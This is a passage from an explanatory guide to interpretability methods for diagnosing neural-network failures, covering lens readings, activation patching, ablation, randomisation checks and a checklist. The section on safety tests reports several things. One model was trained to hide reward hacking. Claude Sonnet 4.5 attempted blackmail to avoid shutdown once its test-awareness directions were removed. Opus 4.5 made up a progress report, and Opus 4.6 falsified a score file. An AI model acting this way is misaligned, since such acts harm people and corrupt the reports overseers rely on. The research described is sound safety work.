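Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such exchanges produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. To check whether the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8", the researchers also exchanged the answers' own directions. Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model used "spider" to work out the number.

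They also tested whether the lens picks out the part of the activations that matters. They found each concept's direction by another method, then split it into a combination of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part had only 6% to 7% of the variance. In a task where the model had to name something it had chosen, swapping the lens part brought the intended word into the top five outputs 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. As in Lampinen and colleagues' networks, a component's share of the variance was a poor guide to its importance.

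A word can appear in readings of a model's hidden representations without affecting the output. When Claude read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readings in every version of the task. When researchers asked for a famous author in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the representations changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. The continuation must have relied on information the swap didn't change, so an investigator has to repeat the intervention for the particular behaviour that went wrong.

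The researchers also tested the method on models with implanted faults. One model had learned to please the biases of an automated grader and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readings even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in the readings of a comparison model without the fault. Neither word appeared when the researchers used the logit lens. They knew which words to count because they already knew the fault, an advantage that someone investigating an unexplained failure doesn't have.

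### Readings from safety tests

The lens also tests evaluation awareness more directly than a probe does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens readings before the model had written anything. The researchers removed the directions for these and similar words and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

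The unaltered model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. With the directions removed, it wrote this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 7% (13 of 180). In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so the signs of a test were only one reason for its good behaviour. Removing any set of active directions can disturb a model's reasoning, and removing the same number of unrelated ones would show how much of the 7% comes from that disturbance.

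Anthropic has used such readings to re-examine cases from its own safety audits. One case is in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's testing. An automated auditor gave the model fake search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and instead reported progress in interpretability that it had made up. Judging from the text alone, the model might have been hiding bad news about its developer. The readings at the search results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model represented the results as an attempt to manipulate it. That would explain why it left the results out, but not why it made up others.

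During its pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file of scores. "Manipulation" appeared in the readings of its hidden representations as it typed the false values. The misconduct was already visible in the file, but the reading adds evidence that the edit wasn't an innocent mistake.

The lens reads only concepts named by a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and the lens doesn't show how they relate. Readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise, and some later ones can't be interpreted. Most checks of the lens used Anthropic's own models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Because the vocabulary contains many thousands of words, a few suspicious ones will turn up by chance. The investigator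 should therefore write down which words would count as evidence before looking at the readings, and also count those words in readings from the same model's ordinary conversations.

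## Testing whether a difference in activations caused the failure

Liu and colleagues blamed the misclassification of pandas on a channel for black ears that had stopped responding, but they didn't test this by restoring its activation. The lost response could therefore be the cause of the error or just another effect of the attack.

### Five claims about a property

An investigator can make five claims about a property of the activations, such as the strength of an ear feature. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

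| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A probe can read the property from the activations | The probe predicts it on inputs outside its training data, and does better than a probe on an untrained network |
| The property differs between good and bad cases | Its average differs between failing inputs and matched inputs that the network gets right |
| The network uses the property | Changing it in the activations changes the output more than other changes of the same size do |
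| The property caused this failure | Correcting it on the failing input, and nothing else, restores the right answer |
| Removing the cause prevents such failures in use | After the repair, the network makes fewer errors on new field data |

Each claim can be true while the one below it is false. For example, a probe may be able to read a feature that doesn't differ between the network's failures and successes. The earlier crop classifier answers "diseased" when 2b + l is positive, where b is the background and l is the lesion, each +1 for disease or −1 for health. A probe could read l perfectly. But the background alone determines the answer, so among diseased leaves in the field, l has the same average, 0.8, on the images the network gets wrong as on those it gets right.

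An activation can also differ between inputs without affecting the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network with one input x, three hidden neurons and one output. The hidden activations are (x, 0, x) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output equals x. The first neuron's activation is 1 for an input of 1 and 5 for an input of 5, but its output weight is zero, so it has no effect on the output.

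Even a property that the network uses may not have caused a particular failure. Suppose the background and lesion features are both wrong for a diseased leaf, so b = −1, l = −1 and the crop classifier's score is −3. Correcting the lesion feature raises the score to −1, which shows that the network uses it, but the answer is still "healthy". Correcting the background feature instead raises the score to +1 and changes the answer to "diseased".

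Correcting one set of failures may not prevent others. Liao and colleagues' denoiser, for example, corrected many attacked images but worked only against attackers who didn't adapt to it.

### Ways to intervene

The last three claims require an intervention, and investigators have five main methods. Ablation removes a neuron, channel or direction to see what the network does without it. The crudest version sets the activation to zero. If a neuron's activation lies between 4 and 6 on every ordinary image, later layers have never received a zero from it, so setting it to zero may severely disrupt the output even if variation between 4 and 6 has little effect. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for studying networks that score language models' answers, warns that zero ablation always produces unfamiliar activations and recommends it only when there is no pair of inputs to compare.

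Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset, which is usually closer to what the later layers normally receive. For a direction v of length one, the formula is

h ← h + (m − v·h)v

where m is the average of v·h. The position along v becomes the same for every input, and everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it had when the network processed another input. This is more precise than ablation because only the differences between the two inputs can have an effect.

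Steering, which Wang and colleagues used with the toxic persona, shows how a direction can affect the output, but the direction may not have had that effect in the failure. If a feature's strength differs by 2 between the clean and failing inputs, but the investigator has to add 15 to change the answer, that feature is unlikely to have caused the failure by itself.

Editing the input, for instance by pasting noodles beside a frying pan, doesn't require access to the activations. It also tests the whole network, including layers the investigator hasn't examined. However, one edit usually changes many features, so the investigator can learn that noodles matter without learning which direction represents them.

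Changing the training data tests why the network came to rely on a feature. Zech and colleagues did this by balancing their data so that pneumonia was equally common at two hospitals. This is the slowest method. The investigator should also train several networks on each version of the data, because two networks trained on the same data can differ by chance.

### A patching example

For an attacked image and its clean original, patching has four steps:

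1. Run the network on the clean image and store its activations.
2. Run it on the attacked image, but replace one channel or direction with its stored value.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record the logits.
4. Repeat for other channels, layers and images.

In a network where each layer takes input only from the previous layer, replacing all of a layer's activations with those from the clean image always restores the clean output, because the later layers receive the same input as before. The test is informative only when the investigator replaces some of the layer's activations and leaves the rest unchanged.

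The choice of inputs determines what the test can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the activations that deal with the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation locates those that deal with the language. Neither would find activations that respond to all questions about places. For crops, a laboratory photograph and an unrelated field photograph differ in too many ways, so it is better to compare photographs of the same leaf on two backgrounds.

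The usual measure is the score margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the wrong class's. Suppose the margin is 4.0 on the clean image and −2.0 on the failing one, and patching an ear direction raises it from −2.0 to 2.5:

recovered share = (patched − failing) / (clean − failing) = (2.5 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 75%

The network now gives the right answer, and the patch has restored three-quarters of the lost margin. To check whether any change of this size would do the same, the investigator moves the failing activations the same distance in each of a hundred random directions. If the highest resulting margin is −1.4, the best random change recovers only 10% of the loss.

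A random direction is a weak control, because in a large layer it hardly overlaps with anything the network uses. A stricter control is to take the difference between the activations of two other images, scale it to the same length and add it to the failing activations. This changes the activations in a way that real images differ, but the change is unrelated to the suspected ears.

A patch can raise the margin without restoring the logit of the correct class. Suppose the logits for "panda" and "monkey" were 6 and 2 on the clean image, and 3 and 5 on the failing one. After the patch they could be 5.5 and 3, or 3 and 0.5. Both give a margin of 2.5, but in the second case the patch only lowered the "monkey" logit. Even a patch that damaged the network and sent both logits to zero would score a recovery of 33%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits too.

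They also recommend calculating several measures, and trust the margin most when the measures disagree. If there were only two classes, the patch in the example would raise the probability of "panda" from 12% to 92%, compared with 98% on the clean image, and so recover 93% of the lost probability. Accuracy is even cruder, because raising the margin from −2.0 to −0.1 would not change it, while raising the margin from −0.1 to 0.1 would look like a full recovery.

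### Patching in both directions

The investigator should also copy the ear activations from the attacked run into the clean run. This tests whether the clean activations are necessary for the right answer. Restoring them in the failing run tests whether they are sufficient, and the two tests can give different results.

Suppose the network answers "panda" only if it detects both black ears and a white face, and the attack has suppressed both. Restoring either feature alone in the attacked run doesn't bring back "panda", because the other is still missing. But damaging either one in the clean run makes the network stop answering "panda". Someone who tried only restoring features one at a time would wrongly dismiss both.

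Now suppose that either feature alone is enough for the network to output "panda". Restoring either one repairs the failing run, but damaging only one in the clean run has no effect because the other is still there. Someone who only damaged features in the clean run, one at a time, would again miss both.

Real networks usually fall between these extremes. If putting the attacked ear activations into the clean run lowers the margin from 4.0 to 1.0, they reproduce half of the fall caused by the attack, even though restoring the clean ear activations in the attacked run recovered 75% of it. Other features must be supporting the right answer in the clean run.

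Some language models also contain backup components, which become active only when another part stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding by McGrath and colleagues that such backups compensated for about 70% of a lost contribution, so an ablation would show only about 30% of the component's normal effect. Other components consistently work against the right answer, so removing them can raise the recovered share above 100%.

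### Patches that open a dormant pathway

An investigator can also patch along a direction that a computer has found by searching for the largest effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed without revealing how the network normally works. In their three-neuron network, the activations are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Patching from the second into the first along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) gives

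(1, 0, 1) + (3.54 − 0.71) × (0.71, 0.71, 0) ≈ (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. But normally the input reaches the output only through the third neuron, which this patch didn't change. The first neuron varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The patch used that variation to switch on the second neuron, which can affect the output but is normally always zero.

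To look for this in a real model, Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone. The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The researchers searched for a direction that represents which name came first, both in the residual stream and in the ninth layer's MLP, a block of neurons to which earlier work had attributed almost no role in this task.

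The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the right name's margin over the wrong one. A value above 100% means the wrong name was ahead on average. A negative value means the patch increased the right name's margin.

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
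| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions in its activations have no effect on its output. For the residual stream, the disconnected part is approximated from three components known to read the signal. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect without that part. Patching the full direction made the model choose the wrong name in 74.8% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which erased anything the layer had learned.

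The same mistake is easy to make with image classifiers, because the last hidden layer usually has many directions that don't affect the logits, and any of them may vary with the property the investigator cares about.

A successful repair can mislead in a similar way, because editing a layer can change a model's answer even if the fact is stored elsewhere. For example, researchers can make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by editing the weights of one layer. Makelov and colleagues closely imitated such edits by changing the activations along a single direction, over a range of layers in a larger model. The effect almost vanished when they removed the disconnected part of that direction.

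Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They point out that a test that removes the disconnected part of a direction would reject even the third neuron, which everyone agrees is the real pathway. The neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the whole direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching along the connected part alone changes it only to 1.8, so the test removes 80% of the effect of a genuine direction.

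They also argue that finding a direction that changes 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing. The margin can fall by a large proportion without any important change. If the model's probability for the right name goes from 50.5% to 50.25%, the margin roughly halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so one that consistently shifts half the margin matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

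Wu and colleagues criticise the Eiffel Tower experiments too, because each search used a single pair of facts. Many directions can turn one chosen answer into another, so a search needs many examples, and the direction it finds needs to be tested on different ones. The original study used new names and sentences for its Mary-and-John test, so this objection doesn't apply to that test.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since both found a direction in the residual stream that changes about 70% to 75% of answers and almost no effect in the MLP by the same measure. An investigator can avoid much of the dispute by searching for directions where all the relevant information has to pass, and by comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole component. A component with no overall effect could still contain two signals that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think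 this is probably uncommon.

### Repeating the analysis on a randomised network

Replacing trained weights with random ones can also test methods other than patching. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed it for heat maps that show which pixels affect a network's answer. They replaced the weights all at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the output backwards, then drew the maps again. A map that hardly changes can't be explaining what the network learned.

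For a network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, which gives (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). If the second pixel is black (zero), the map is zero there whatever the weights are. The outline of a bright object on a black background can therefore stay visible after the weights are randomised. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes a bird whose outline stays visible throughout the test with such a method, although the map gets noisier.

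A second check is to train the network on random labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), many methods still produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero, even though the network classified digits no better than chance. Only two of the tested methods fully passed both checks.

Later studies defended some of the methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that several do respond to random weights when researchers don't multiply the maps by the input. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) redesigned the task so that each image contained two objects and only one determined the label. The maps then highlighted the right object and looked different for a random network. Plain gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation both passed, so the check may be too weak to show which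 is better.

Passing the randomisation test is therefore a minimum requirement, and researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports how strongly a new classifier's maps correlate before and after randomisation. An investigator can also repeat a probe or a search for a direction on an untrained copy of the network, as Rauber and colleagues did with their t-SNE maps.

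### Explanations that fit only familiar data

An explanation of a network is usually a simplified version of it, for example one that keeps only a few directions. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such versions still match the original on unfamiliar data. They trained small language models on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten levels deep. The models had to predict which bracket closes next.

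Researchers simplified a model that processes sequences of brackets by reducing the number of dimensions in the vectors that its second layer uses to decide which earlier brackets to read. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified model would have predicted failures that didn't happen.

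A simplified model can also hide some of the original's failures. Friedman and colleagues made the layer read only the bracket it scored highest. The simplified model matched the original on new arrangements, but did slightly better on deeper nesting, where the original was about 75% accurate.

The researchers found a similar gap in larger models trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. In the worst case, simplifying one component reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, so not every shift exposes the problem. The gaps may arise because the simplification drops low-variance features that matter mainly on unfamiliar data. The models were still small, and the researchers simplified only one component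 at a time.

Features from sparse autoencoders can also fail when the input distribution shifts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the text into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The label "mentions of living rooms" had seemed accurate, but it applied only to English text.

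The paper's main experiment compared probes trained on autoencoder features with ordinary probes trained on a language model's activations, across 113 yes-or-no tasks. The researchers expected the autoencoders to help when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test data had shifted, but found no consistent advantage in any of these cases. With plenty of balanced data, autoencoder probes outperformed ordinary probes on only 2.2% of the tasks.

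Some apparent successes of the autoencoder probes also depended on a weak comparison. When these probes could use every token instead of only the last, they outperformed ordinary probes 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probes a good way to use every token as well. In another case, an autoencoder feature showed that text written by ChatGPT tended to end in a full stop and human text in a space, so a probe could tell them apart by their endings alone. An ordinary probe also revealed this flaw in the data.

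The autoencoders sometimes did better. One feature did much better than an ordinary probe on the mislabelled examples in a set of sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or not. Gallifant and colleagues also reported an advantage on safety-related datasets, though they compared their method only with probes of a single token. The 113 tasks tested how well a probe can detect a known property, so the results don't rule out using autoencoders to find an unexpected one, as Wang and colleagues did. But if an ordinary probe detects the property just as well, the autoencoder hasn't added evidence about the cause.

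### Why a laboratory test may not carry over

A wrong explanation of the crop classifier can pass a laboratory test. Suppose an investigator believes the classifier diagnoses disease from the lesion, when its answer depends only on the background. The lesion and background point to the same diagnosis in 86% of laboratory images, so the investigator would predict the classifier's answer correctly 86% of the time. In the field they match in only 50% of images, so the investigator's predictions would be no better than chance.

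Patching can only trace differences between the inputs the investigator chose. If every laboratory photograph has a paper background, no patch between two of them will show how the network responds to soil. The investigator therefore has to repeat the decisive test on field images, preferably from a farm or hospital whose data weren't used to form the explanation.

### Fixing the prediction in advance

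An investigator who tests enough channels will find one that seems to explain the failure. Suppose a layer has 2,048 channels, none of which affects the failure, and the investigator treats a channel as relevant if patching it beats 99% of random controls. About 20 channels will pass by chance. The investigator can avoid this by choosing a channel using some of the failures, then writing down what patching it should do to the others before testing it on them.

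A useful prediction gives the inputs, the measurement, the expected size of the effect and the result that would refute it. For a crop classifier, we might predict that replacing soil with grey paper will correct at least half of the errors on photographs from two new farms, while swapping one patch of soil for another will correct fewer than a tenth. If the grey paper corrects only 15% of the errors, the background can't be the main cause on those farms, even if earlier cases suggested it was.

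Testing the edit on only a few new failures gives an imprecise estimate of how often it works. If it corrects 18 out of 30, the observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The other 12 failures may have a different cause, so the investigator should report them separately instead of extending the explanation to cover them.

A proposed repair also needs testing on images that the network already classifies correctly. If the network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 photographs, and the repair corrects 50 of those errors but introduces 90 new ones, accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, even though the diagnosis was right for half of the original failures.

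### A checklist for reading other people's results

These questions apply to any published claim that a hidden representation explains a failure:

1. Which of the five claims do the authors make, and which does their evidence support? A probe or a map alone can't show that the network uses a property.
2. Did they check the preprocessing and the labels before blaming the network?
3. How did they choose the failures they show, and how many did they examine in total?
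4. Did they compare their intervention with others of the same size, including some taken from real activations?
5. Did they both restore the activation in failing cases and damage it in good ones?
6. Do they report the separate logits, and how often the answer changed, as well as the average margin?
7. If a search found the direction, did they test it on new inputs and compare it with the whole component?
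8. Does the analysis give a different result on an untrained network or on one trained with random labels?
9. Did they give a simpler method the same effort and data?
10. Did the decisive test use field data from a source they hadn't already studied?
11. Did they write down the prediction before the test, including what would refute it?
12. What share of new failures did the repair correct, and how many correct answers did it break?
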